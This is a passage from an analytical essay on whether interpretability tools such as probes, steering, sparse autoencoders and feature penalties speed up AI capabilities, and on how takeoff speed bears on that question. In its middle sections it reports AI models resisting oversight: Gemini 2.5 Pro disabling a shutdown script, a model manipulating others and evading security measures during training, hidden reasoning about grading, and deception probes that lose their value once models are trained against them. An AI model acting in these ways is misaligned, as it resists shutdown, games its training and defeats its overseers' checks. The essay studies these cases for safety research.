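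Prasad and colleagues compared the probes with Gemma's grades of its own replies, on a scale from 1 to 10, and with Gemini using web search. With 256 candidates to choose from, the probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's. Gemma's activations evidently held information about the quality of a reply that its grades didn't reflect. The researchers estimate that using Gemini to reward the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes. The lower figure covers running the probes but not the labels they learned from. The main results don't include a model trained on Gemini's rewards, so they don't show how much quality is lost by using the cheaper probes. Gemini also supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so any systematic error it makes would affect both, although the researchers checked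 samples by hand.

By the earlier distinctions, reducing hallucinations is a repair. Gemma could correct a claim only if its parameters already contained the right fact, and a retraction adds no knowledge. The reward's low cost seems more important for spillover. Many useful tasks have no automatic check, and a developer who could score them at a ninetieth of the cost would probably train on more of them. Prasad and colleagues suggest flattery and needlessly long code as the next targets.

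### Adding a bad trait so that the model doesn't learn it

Two methods from 2025 show how to change what training pushes a model to learn. Both apply to fine-tuning, where a developer or customer trains a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which can cause side effects such as emergent misalignment.

Anthropic's method uses persona vectors, directions that correspond to character traits such as malice. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated process can extract a vector from only a description of the trait. The model answers the same questions with and without the trait, and the vector is the difference between the average activations. In preventative steering, the engineer adds this vector to the residual stream during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

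Adding a malice vector to a model's activity during fine-tuning can keep the model from becoming more malicious. Suppose the training examples are easiest to predict when activity along the malice direction is 6, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the parameters to supply the missing 5. If the engineer adds the 5 from outside, training doesn't push the parameters to supply it, and the activity returns to 1 when the engineer removes the vector. If the engineer adds 8, the total starts at 9, so training tends to push the model's own contribution down.

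Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested this independently in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), using a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on subtly harmful answers from four fields and then asked it general questions. The table shows the share of misaligned answers. The last column is for a black-box alternative, in which they added 5% more data from ordinary harmless conversations, choosing those that misaligned models predict unusually poorly.

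| Harmful training data | No safeguard | Preventative steering | Selected harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01% | 0.08% | 0.30% |
| Legal advice | 25.29% | 1.00% | 0.79% |
| Medical advice | 19.75% | 0.17% | 1.48% |
| Security advice | 26.25% | 1.75% | 1.26% |

On average, steering removed 96.6% of the misalignment and the selected data removed 94.3%. These are single runs, so the difference probably means nothing. Steering also stopped the model from learning some of what was in the examples. With steering, the model gave harmful answers to 30% of medical questions, compared with 52% without a safeguard. That reduction is desirable here, but steering might also keep a model from fully learning a customer's unusual but legitimate task. The selected data didn't have this effect, and Kaczér and colleagues prefer it overall.

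Steering did not hold back learning on the harmless fine-tuning tasks they tried. When they taught the model to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, it scored 48.8% with steering and 41.6% without, and the advantage persisted when they repeated the experiment. They don't explain the advantage, but if it holds up, it is a small capability gain from a tool built for safety.

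In reinforcement learning, however, the malice vector hurt performance. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66% to 91% on school mathematics when trained without the vector, stayed at 66% when it was applied weakly, and fell to 38% when it was applied strongly. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning uses answers someone else has written, while in reinforcement learning the model has to write its own, and the vector interferes with them.

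Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, removes a concept from the model's activity during training. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), the engineer picks a few directions and subtracts the model's activity along them every time it processes a training example. This is ordinary ablation, applied during training. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, ablating five perpendicular directions sets the activity along those five to zero and leaves the other 4,091 dimensions unchanged.

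Unlike deleting the pirate direction from the gradient, this method deletes the concept's direction from the activations. The model can't use the concept at that layer to predict the text, so training favours some other way of fitting the examples. This helps only if there is another way. A model can predict bad medical advice by being wrong about medicine, without being malicious in general, but any model that predicts pirate text well has to produce pirate words.

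The same paper also tested concept ablation on the traces that fine-tuning on a narrow topic leaves in a model's activations. Removing five directions in the middle layer weakened the traces somewhat, but much of the effect remained in every model.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a penalty more like the one for Chinese features. They found features that could cause misalignment in a normal model and reduce it in a misaligned one. During fine-tuning, they penalised the square of any rise in these features above their level in the original model. If a feature goes from 2 to 5, the penalty is 9, and if it falls to 1, there is none. Averaged over six kinds of harmful advice, misalignment fell by 93%. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by about 4%. However, the misalignment could return if fine-tuning went on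 long enough.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their method balanced safety and usefulness better than preventative steering and several other methods. They don't list selected harmless data among those methods, so the two studies don't show whether looking inside the model works better than choosing better examples. For now, there is little reason to think these repairs need interpretability.

### Why safety researchers want a check kept out of training

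Many safety researchers would object to these methods even if they worked perfectly on the fault in question. Their argument goes:

1. To know whether a model is safe, developers need a check that they haven't used in training.
2. Training against a signal can make the signal uninformative.
3. So developers who train on a model's internals may lose the check that interpretability could have given them.

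The first premise also holds in school, where a teacher who hands out the exam questions in advance learns little from the marks. Amodei hopes to use interpretability as a held-out test, one that the model has not been trained on.

Some made-up numbers show what a developer could lose. Suppose that 10% of models are deceptive, and a probe flags 90% of the deceptive ones and 5% of the honest ones. If it finds nothing wrong with a model, the probability that the model is deceptive is

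0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 1.2%

If the probe flags only 20% of deceptive models after training against it, the same clean result leaves the probability of deception at 8.6%. If it flags 5% of them, the probability is 10%, the same as before the test. The developer would still see a reassuring result in both cases.

For the second premise, several groups have found in experiments that training against an internal signal can make that signal less informative, though this depends on how they use it in training.

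Besides the first two premises, the third step assumes that developers would test with the same signal they trained on, or with one that fails along with it. It also matters whether they have another way to find out the truth. They can look up whether Gemma invented a date, but not whether a model intends to deceive them, so a probe for deception would be much harder to replace than one for hallucinations.

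### Frozen probes and separate tools

Goodfire's first reply is that its probe still worked after training. Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations instead of the frozen copy's, and the probes were just as good at choosing successful corrections. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that when Goodfire trained for too long, the model became incoherent before the probe stopped working. He suggests that it was easier for Gemma to invent fewer facts than to keep inventing them without losing reward.

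The result covers one behaviour in one model of modest size, under a particular amount of training. McGrath calls it an update and doesn't claim to have settled the matter. At the present level of understanding, he would not use the technique on a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, wouldn't recommend using it to make a model less deceptive. Researchers can confirm that a hallucination probe still works because they can check the facts, but the harder cases, where they have no such check, remain untested.

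The second reply is to train with one set of tools and test with another. Training tools run on every example, so they have to be fast, and McGrath proposes autoencoders and similar methods for this. A final test happens once, so it can use slower tools, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model, or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

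How much this helps depends on whether the tools miss the same deceptive models. If two tools each miss 20% of them independently, only 4% get past both. If they miss the same 20%, the second tool adds nothing. McGrath concedes in a footnote that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, and he thinks shared principles limit how different the tools can be. He has more hope for flexible tools, such as activation oracles. Nobody has yet shown that testing with one tool stays reliable after a large training run has used the others.

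A participant in *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, an online discussion of McGrath's essay, doubted that splitting the gradient into parts makes training safer. It would help only if researchers could identify every part and interpret it correctly, and they can't. Because the known features are a small share of the concepts in a large model, this is a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee, though less so for someone who wants to change a single behavior, such as talking like a pirate.

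### Nanda's case for doing the research

Neel Nanda, who worked on concept ablation fine-tuning, thinks people have declared all research on training on internals off limits because of untested assumptions. He doesn't know whether training on internals would be good for frontier models. Nobody knows whether training against a frozen probe stops a new probe from working, or whether it affects other kinds of tool, and he wants researchers to find out. Safety will require training models to behave well where good behaviour is hard to specify, and some things, such as whether a model did something for the right reasons, may be easier to specify using the model's internals.

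He is more hopeful about preventing emergent misalignment, because it is easier for an intervention to shift a model between two ways of fitting the data than to block the only way. He worries more about developers who retrain their probe every hundred steps or so, since that puts pressure on the model to become hard to probe at all. He also points out that developers already train on behaviour, which is an imperfect proxy too, and that interpretability is not yet a proven test.

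Critics answer that training on behaviour is different because it leaves other evidence to check. If a developer trains against bad behaviour and it disappears, someone can still examine the model's written reasoning, and then its activations. If the developer has also trained on the activations, it is hard to say what to examine next. Nanda responds that "internals" covers many techniques, and one may still work when another fails.

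The critics also think companies will probably use a method that improves a product unless someone has shown that it spoils a safety test, when the companies should have to show that it doesn't. Nanda thinks it would be easy to get someone to run the experiment that shows the harm. That would help only if the result came before companies started using the method and they paid attention to it.

Both sides have reason to want small experiments that measure the damage. They disagree mostly about what happens to the methods afterwards, which is why so much of the debate has centred on one company.

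### The dispute over Goodfire

In February 2026, Goodfire announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. On LessWrong, *themanxloiner's shortform* asked whether this was a big deal for interpretability. One reader replied that there was now a company whose whole value came from using interpretability to measure misalignment and training against that measurement, and that this would probably make interpretability harder.

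McGrath joined the discussion and said he would endorse the technique for a frontier model only after finding a strong solution for separating training from testing. He also promised that Goodfire would not work on superintelligence that improves itself. The critic asked how that promise fitted with selling to the leading AI companies, several of which say they are trying to build it.

McGrath thought they were highly unlikely to be major customers. There are very few of them, and each would want exclusive rights, so a deal would have to be enormous. A company paying that much would have a strong reason to develop the technique itself. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire works with organisations in the life sciences, finance and government, among others, in deals that start at seven figures.

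McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, declined to rule out all work with frontier developers. He said Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools, and that a method that made models safer would be useless if nobody used it where it mattered. He also mentioned techniques that help alignment while producing "a small but bounded capabilities uplift", such as reducing hallucinations. So he accepts that some spillover is likely and expects it to stay small.

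The critic was partly reassured, but still couldn't see how investors expected to make their money back without frontier training. A large AI company might buy Goodfire, and then none of the commercial obstacles McGrath described would apply. The critic also thought that rewards from probes could go into the last stages of training without major engineering changes, although Nanda and McGrath both expect integration to be hard. The critic also found it hard to trust Goodfire because of agreements that stopped employees from criticising the company. McGrath said these were no longer part of its standard paperwork.

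The worry about an acquisition seems the hardest to answer, because McGrath's conditions describe what he would endorse, and a new owner might have different ones. But this worry is about the incentives of a company that raises a lot of money, so it applies much less to a university group that publishes the same experiment.

### Faster progress and a lost test are different harms

This objection is separate from the worry about capabilities, because either harm can occur without the other. People often confuse the two since both concern developers using interpretability for their own ends. The work on induction heads may have brought some efficient architectures forward by a few months, but nobody trained a model against an induction-head detector, so the work made no test less reliable. A developer might also train a model against a deception probe until the probe became useless, and so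 lose a way of finding out whether to trust the model. The next generation of models would arrive no sooner and be no more capable, so the spillover, T₀ − T, would be zero.

Some training on a model's internals would make the model more useful but might also weaken researchers' ability to detect deception. An example is training against an internal sign of reward hacking, which is when a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it properly.

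Nanda guesses that purely commercial uses, such as getting a model to write tidier code, would damage safety tests less than attempts to train away bad intentions would. If he is right, a researcher who avoids anything that might improve a product could end up working on the uses most likely to damage those tests.

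## Why capabilities teams adopt these tools or leave them unused

The Qwen Team and Goodfire used interpretability tools because they wanted to show what the tools can do. Most engineers on a capabilities team don't have that reason. They need to fix a faulty model by a deadline, and they already know that more training data usually helps.

Their choice is easier to discuss as a comparison. Let V be the value of repairing the fault, p the chance that an interpretability tool leads to a repair, and C the cost of using it. Let q and K be the chance and cost for the best black-box method. The engineer should pick the interpretability tool if

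pV − C > qV − K

which is the same as (p − q)V > C − K. A tool that costs more has to be more likely to work, and a given difference in the odds is worth more when the repair is valuable. If both methods are equally likely to work, the cheaper one wins, however much the other would have taught the engineer about the cause.

The figures below are invented. Each fault costs the company $500,000 if it stays.

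| Fault and method | Chance of repair | Cost | Expected value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common fault, more data | 90% | $20,000 | $430,000 |
| Common fault, interpretability tool | 95% | $60,000 | $415,000 |
| Rare fault, more data | 30% | $150,000 | $0 |
| Rare fault, interpretability tool | 60% | $100,000 | $200,000 |

If a fault spoils 1 answer in 20, an engineer can collect examples in an afternoon, and retraining will probably fix it. The engineer will therefore choose retraining over an interpretability tool, even though the tool is slightly more likely to work. If a fault appears in only 1 answer in 10,000, someone has to check about 5 million answers to find 500 examples, and the model may still not learn much from them. An interpretability tool can start from far fewer examples, as OpenAI's researchers did when they picked out suspicious features from 35 pairs of answers.

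The table leaves out the cost of building the tool. An autoencoder learns the directions of one model, so a team may have to train another for the next model. If that costs $1 million, and the autoencoder gains the team $200,000 over the black-box method on each rare fault, the team needs five such faults to recover the cost. A probe has a large advantage in this comparison because it costs almost nothing to build.

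### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a comparison of this kind in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether they were useful for a task that people outside the field care about. They chose detecting harmful requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak.

The model was the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. The team trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were absent from the training set. Some test prompts looked dangerous but were harmless, such as a request for synonyms of the main words in a harmful text. The score was AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

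An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't separate the training prompts well. A combination of about 20 features could, and it also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

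Smith and colleagues had expected the reverse, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should have less room to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. One reason they were wrong is that the autoencoder loses information when it rewrites the activations. A linear probe trained on the rewritten activations scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the originals on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The researchers also suspect that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

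The autoencoder did help expose a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, a feature for question marks was among the best at telling the two groups apart, because only the harmless dataset contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. The team cleaned up this and other differences before the final comparison, which presumably improved the linear probe too, so the result is a little unfair to autoencoders. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a parallel study on many more datasets, found that simpler methods could uncover such accidental patterns about as well. It also found no way of adding autoencoders to the standard methods that consistently improved results.

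Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people would probably be more impressed by the 0.999 figure than they should be, because nobody had yet had much chance to attack a probe the way users attack a model's refusals.

The result suggests that autoencoders are not worth using for an engineer who knows what to look for, which makes spillover from them less likely. But a probe also reads the model's internals, and this one was accurate, easy to build and needed few resources. A capabilities team could therefore adopt probes even if it ignored the most elaborate interpretability research.

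### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

After these results, and similar ones from other groups, Smith and colleagues gave autoencoder research a lower priority. They thought the field had probably invested too much in it, though they kept autoencoders for investigating puzzling failures. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda complains that the team spent the first half of 2024 improving a mediocre measure of how well autoencoders reconstruct activations, without learning whether the technique was useful.

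By December 2025 the team had turned the lesson into a general rule, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls method minimalism. Researchers should try prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning before anything more complicated, and should develop a new method only when these fail.

The team's investigation of a model that resisted being shut down shows that simple methods can be enough to fix a problem. While solving a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro was warned that the machine would shut it down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Applying internal methods to such a large model would have taken a lot of resources, so the researchers began by reading its reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority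 over everything else, the model complied every time, and they ended the investigation. Finding the responsible circuit would have taken far more work and led to the same fix.

Complexity is a drawback even when a method works. Each extra part adds another setting to tune and more code that can go wrong, and the team warns, "If your thing is too complicated, no one will use it." Capabilities engineers will probably give up on a complicated tool sooner than these researchers, who like interpretability and have spent years on it.

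There is some evidence on the other side. In an experiment at Anthropic that Nanda described to 80,000 Hours, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. A team with a sparse autoencoder won easily, and its member in New York had finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work. An autoencoder should do well on this kind of problem, since the teams didn't know what the goal was. However, the teams also had a dataset that contained some obviously suspicious training documents, and the DeepMind team notes that some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. Engineers looking for an unknown fault in a real model might not have such documents to search.

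### Fitting the tools into a frontier system

A developer of the largest models has to make a tool work at that scale before anyone can use it for debugging. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* shows how much work this can take. To train an autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, Goodfire needed the activations at a single layer for 3 billion tokens, which fill about 33 terabytes even after compression. Collecting them at 100 tokens per second would take about a year.

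Companies run large models on inference servers, programs that process text quickly by merging separate requests, cutting long texts into chunks and splitting the model across several chips. These steps make it hard to tell which activations belong to which token. Goodfire's engineers modified an open-source server to copy out the activations without pausing the model, then matched them to the original texts. One machine with eight processors could then process 14,000 tokens per second, and ten such machines could finish the job in six hours.

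That comes to 480 processor-hours, which is very little for a company that trains models of this size. The engineering was the difficult part, and the next job on a similar server should need less of it. Goodfire sells this kind of work, so it has a reason to make it look manageable. The six hours also exclude training the autoencoder and working out what its features mean. Goodfire ran the model on finished texts. Generating answers, as a model does in reinforcement learning, is slower per token and benefits from optimisations that Goodfire's modified server doesn't support.

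In February 2026, Nanda argued that developers were unlikely to use model internals in frontier training soon because changing their highly optimised systems would be "a massive pain". Someone replied that adding rewards from a probe looked straightforward in post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a model trained on general text into a useful assistant.

Nanda accepted that this particular use would be only "fairly annoying". The developer would have to read the activations while the model was writing, or else run each finished answer through the model again, which is simpler but uses more computing power. Another participant expected to write the code in a few days at most, and thought a probe was too small to interfere with the rest of the system. Reward models, which developers have used in post-training for years, are a precedent, since a typical one is a language model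 with what amounts to a probe on its last layer.

Nanda's remaining objection was that training is delicate and mistakes can be very expensive. The two estimates are easier to reconcile when C includes this risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the code takes $20,000 of an engineer's time and has a 1% chance of ruining the run. The risk adds $500,000 to the cost on a $50 million training run and $10,000 on a $1 million post-training run. So a few days of programming can be most of the cost for a post-training run but a small part of it for a large training run. The first uses in training will therefore probably be in short runs that a company can afford to repeat.

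### Who expects to profit

The autoencoders that Alibaba Cloud gave away with its Qwen-Scope toolkit probably matter more for adoption than the announcement's promotional suggestion that interpretability could become "one of the core engines driving model evolution". Alibaba released 14 sets for seven of its models, so anyone who adapts one of those models doesn't need to train an autoencoder. A small team could find the tool worthwhile for fixing a single persistent fault, but the release doesn't help developers working on a different model.

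Goodfire's $150 million funding round shows that investors expect people to pay for these tools, but it is weaker evidence that many already do. Nanda was unsure where the profits would come from, and thought some investors might be making a speculative bet on an exciting idea, since Golden Gate Claude had impressed many of them. He considered a commercially valuable use plausible, most easily among customers who run open models or train their own.

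In *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026), an episode of the Latent Space podcast, two Goodfire staff members describe the company's products, which include probes that add almost no delay and filters that check each token for safety problems while a model is running. According to the episode notes, Goodfire has to do this work in regulated industries and without seeing sensitive data. These restrictions could make interpretability more attractive than black-box methods. If a hospital can't share its patients' records, for example, fixing a model by collecting more of them becomes expensive or impossible.

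Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, made a broader case in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast from the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital. He compared AI to the steam engine. People built bigger boilers and raised the pressure before they understood thermodynamics, and some engines blew up. The theory later made engines safer and better. But Ho also admitted that the steam engine had started the Industrial Revolution without the theory, and that developers can get very far with AI as a black box. His argument depends mainly on the value of repairing a model, which will rise if people put AI in charge of power grids or large investments. It gives less reason to expect a team making a chatbot slightly better to choose his tools today.

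Amodei expects a different kind of advantage from interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he announced that Anthropic would try to profit from its research, especially in industries where customers need an explanation of a model's decisions. A bank might pay for an explanation of why a model turned down a loan, even if the model had made no mistake. Such sales would bring Anthropic money without directly making its models more capable. But once a company has built the tools for its customers, its own engineers can use them for debugging without having to build them first.

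Governments have a similar interest. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* responds to the worry that officials and soldiers won't use AI systems they can't rely on. If researchers understood the systems better, agencies could adopt them sooner, and the United States could keep its lead over its rivals. The memo recommends that the government fund interpretability research, support joint projects to find and fix security weaknesses in AI systems, and prefer interpretable systems when it buys AI.

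Purchasing rules would change the comparison more directly than research grants would. A developer that might win a large contract has a reason to invest in interpretability tools even if the tools never repair anything. But agencies would need a way to rank AI systems by how well people understand them, which the memo concedes is currently difficult.

The Federation of American Scientists memo also asks the government to make interpretability a strategic priority, a category meant for research that industry is unlikely to fund because it may not pay off quickly. That is hard to reconcile with the enthusiasm of Goodfire's investors. Perhaps companies will pay for probes and debugging tools but not for the basic research that would lead to better ones. In that case, public money would help fund new tools that capabilities teams could also use. The memo treats faster adoption as a benefit,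 so it doesn't consider this a possible harm.

### Pressure inside a company

An interpretability team at a frontier developer works alongside capabilities teams. In 2023, a LessWrong commenter guessed that such a team was under a lot of pressure to produce insights that would help with capabilities. The commenter thought it was generally a mistake to see one team in an organisation as working towards totally different goals from the rest.

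Another commenter thought it somewhat unlikely that this meant managers chose research directions for their effect on capabilities, or set targets that depended on it. The commenter thought it more likely that the researchers had almost complete freedom to choose their projects, and that the company influenced them through hiring and its general culture.

The first commenter then said the pressure was mostly social. Researchers want their colleagues to be excited about their work, and people at an AI company get excited about things that make AI more useful. The commenter thought this was probably not the strongest pressure on the team, but likely a substantial one. The two commenters now mostly agreed, though they still differed about how large the effect was, and neither offered evidence from inside a company.

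In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team responds to the objection that it changed its approach because it needed to prove itself useful to Google. The team denies this, saying that it has a lot of autonomy and that several researchers outside the big AI companies had recommended the same approach. That is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that managers ordered the change, but it is less convincing about social pressure, which people may not notice in themselves. Still, the problems the team recommends, such as stopping a model from behaving differently during tests, don't look like ones it picked to please a product team.

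### What developers report doing

The best evidence of adoption would be a developer's account of how it built a model. For many new models, the developer publishes a system card describing the model's abilities and safety tests. These cards and related reports mention interpretability, but using it to find a problem before release is different from using it to fix the problem during development.

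| Model | Use of internals | Kind of use | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Subtracting a direction for test awareness | Inspection before release | A more informative misalignment test |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Describing activations behind foreign-language replies | Inspection of early versions before release | Discovery of faulty training data |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Flagging training transcripts by their features | Monitoring of training | Discovery of manipulation and rule-breaking |
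| Qwen3 | Penalising or amplifying features during training | Published demonstration of repair | Fewer language switches and loops |

The third case is Anthropic's most recent. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of this part of the system card for Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic used an automated system to pick out reinforcement learning transcripts in which certain features were unusually active. They included episodes where the model manipulated others strategically or got around security measures. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that, in the audit before release, their descriptions of activations showed the model reasoning about how a training task would be graded, which it had not mentioned in its written answer.

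Google DeepMind has also searched transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning, apparently by studying only the text. The researchers found some awareness of being tested, along with odd signs of frustration such as "My trust in reality is fading". So developers can find strange behaviour in training without looking at activations, though they would miss anything the model didn't write down. Nobody has published a comparison of the two methods on the same transcripts, which would show how much the internal tools add.

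In February 2026, Nanda was not impressed by the system cards. He noted that Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in them, and he thought its uses were experimental and that nothing important depended on them. He considered probes for detecting misuse the only application of model internals that had proved useful. He wrote this before the Mythos Preview results came out, but those results also concern finding problems.

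There is little public evidence that developers have used these tools to repair models that customers use. Goodfire reports business customers, but a product such as a probe that monitors a running model may leave the model itself unchanged. Alibaba didn't name any released Qwen model that it had repaired using features, although it would have had good reason to do so, which suggests that the methods were still experimental in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's system cards don't report such repairs either, but this is weaker evidence because the cards mainly describe tests, and a developer has little reason to tell competitors how it fixed an ordinary fault.

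Inspecting a model can also lead to repairs that nobody credits to interpretability. If engineers discover that a model represents its grader internally during training, they will probably check the grader for flaws and fix any they find. The next training run then rewards the model for doing the task properly. The improvement would come from an ordinary change to the training task, and the system card might mention interpretability only as a safety check.

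## How the speed of AI progress changes the argument

The claim's fourth premise is that a slow takeoff leaves time for adoption. In 2026, developers' use of interpretability is mostly experimental. It could become routine if they have years to get used to the tools, but it probably won't if AI goes from today's systems to transformative ones within a few months.

### What counts as slow

A takeoff is the period in which AI grows from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. In a short study for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo compares this scale with a test Paul Christiano proposed in 2018. By Christiano's test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before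 the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

A slow takeoff in this sense is still very fast by ordinary standards. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. An eight-year takeoff would be moderate on Bostrom's scale and could easily be slow on Christiano's.

Kokotajlo searched estimates of world output since prehistory for a precedent for anything faster. He looked for times when output doubled without having first doubled over a period at most four times as long. He found two, one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, about when farming began, and one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, though the figures for those periods are very rough. A fast takeoff would therefore be the first in about 5,000 years. That is some reason to be surprised by one, but a fairly weak reason, because no earlier technology could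 do research.

The main argument for a slow takeoff is that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, and it will already have changed much of the economy. The usual counterexample is the chimpanzee, whose brain is much like ours but which has had far less influence on the world. Defenders answer that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, while AI developers try to make every model useful. Their opponents think a small addition to a design can still bring a wide range of abilities at once, whatever the designer intended.

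Christiano's test also has a weakness, because economic output can lag behind the technology. As *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out, AI could develop slowly and still fail the test. Suppose AI's output quadruples every year, from 1 to 4, 16, 64 and 256, while the rest of the economy produces a constant 100. World output then goes from 101 to 104, 116, 164 and 356. The takeoff counts as fast because world output more than doubles in the last year and had never doubled before. But engineers at an AI company would have seen AI's output grow at the same rate for four years, with plenty of time to adopt a useful tool, and their experience matters more for spillover than the world output figures do.

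### Soon, fast and smooth

In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon admits to having long misread "slow takeoff" as a claim about how many years takeoff would take. The word "slow" conflates when transformative AI arrives, how long the final rise lasts, and whether the rise is continuous. For example, a five-year rise that begins in 2027 is over by 2032, while a sudden jump in 2045 comes much later but leaves people less time to react. Raemon weakly expects a continuous rise to be faster in calendar time, because developers would use each generation of AI to help build the next. If the rise is sudden, they probably won't have applied AI seriously to AI development until near the end. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp" takeoff.

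A later start to the rapid rise in AI capabilities gives developers more time to adopt today's interpretability tools before it begins, and a longer rise gives them more time to adopt tools invented during it. A jump to a radically different design could limit spillover, because an autoencoder or a probe is built for one model and much of what engineers learned from it may not carry over.

Progress can be continuous and still alarming. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an article about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares continuous progress to skiing down Mount Everest, where no point on the slope is much lower than the point a millimetre away. Davidson expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. The odds he gives in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* are conditional on AGI arriving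 by 2100 and depend on which kind of work he counts.

| Time from 20% to 100% automation | Cognitive tasks in the whole economy | AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | about 10% | – |
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

The last column is more gradual because Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, so by the time AI can do a fifth of the tasks in the economy, it would already be doing more than a fifth of AI research. This column is also more relevant here, because the adopters would be capabilities teams. It gives roughly a 70% chance that they have at least three years.

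### What more time does for spillover and for safety

An engineer chooses an interpretability tool over a black-box method when the better chance of a repair is worth the extra cost. During a slow takeoff, companies give AI more valuable work, so each failure costs them more and a repair is worth more. The tools also get cheaper to use as people share software and learn which methods don't work, and a company that trains many models can spread the engineering cost over all of them.

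Goodfire expects its methods to develop gradually. McGrath says developers can already detect and shape broad traits such as verbosity or caution fairly easily, and he thinks they can move on to subtler behavior one step at a time. The work can become useful before anyone understands a whole model. He expects most of the early benefit in post-training, when the model has already formed most of its concepts. This is a company's plan for its own product, but a slow takeoff would allow this kind of adoption.

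Slower AI progress gives safety researchers more time to test and improve their tools. They can try a deception probe on current models, find out where it fails, and improve it before anyone has to depend on it. If developers release one generation of models a year and a tool takes two and a half years to become usable, researchers can test it on seven or eight generations during a ten-year takeoff, but on none during a one-year takeoff.

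A slow takeoff would also mean more years with models that people have some hope of understanding. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports Olah's guess that very simple models are easy to interpret, and that somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to represent concepts clearly. Olah had found that stronger image networks had clearer concepts, and he expected this to continue up to about human level. Beyond that, he expected models to start using concepts that are still crisp but alien to people. Hubinger comments that tools that work up to AGI, though perhaps not far past it, are still pretty useful if takeoff is continuous. In a later review of the post, Daniel Filan was not convinced by the evidence from images. He argued that even if a network's concepts look human, it is hard to reason about them with confidence without knowing how the network constructs them.

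In a fast takeoff, interpretability tools adopted at the ordinary pace may come too late to help with either safety or capabilities. The meaning of a model's components drifts during training, which McGrath lists as an unsolved problem, so tools built early can become outdated. Engineers can rebuild them if they have a year, but they may never catch up if an important new model appears every few weeks.

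A single deep insight could matter more in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. Suppose someone studying circuits works out why models need so much more data than people do. A developer could use that without two years of tool-building, by changing the training algorithm and starting a new run. A rival might reach the same idea by another route four months later. That delay would be a small part of a slow takeoff but could be most of a fast one.

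### Olah's hopes for the field in 2019

Olah wanted machine learning to become a different kind of science, in which deliberate design replaced trial and error and many researchers catalogued circuits instead of building new models.

He expected that if partly understanding a model became normal, people would notice how much they didn't know, though this benefit would be hard to measure. Someone who has only ever seen bridges made by piling up wood doesn't know what to worry about in a bigger bridge, but after watching an engineer analyse a structure, they would be alarmed to find that a bridge hadn't been analysed.

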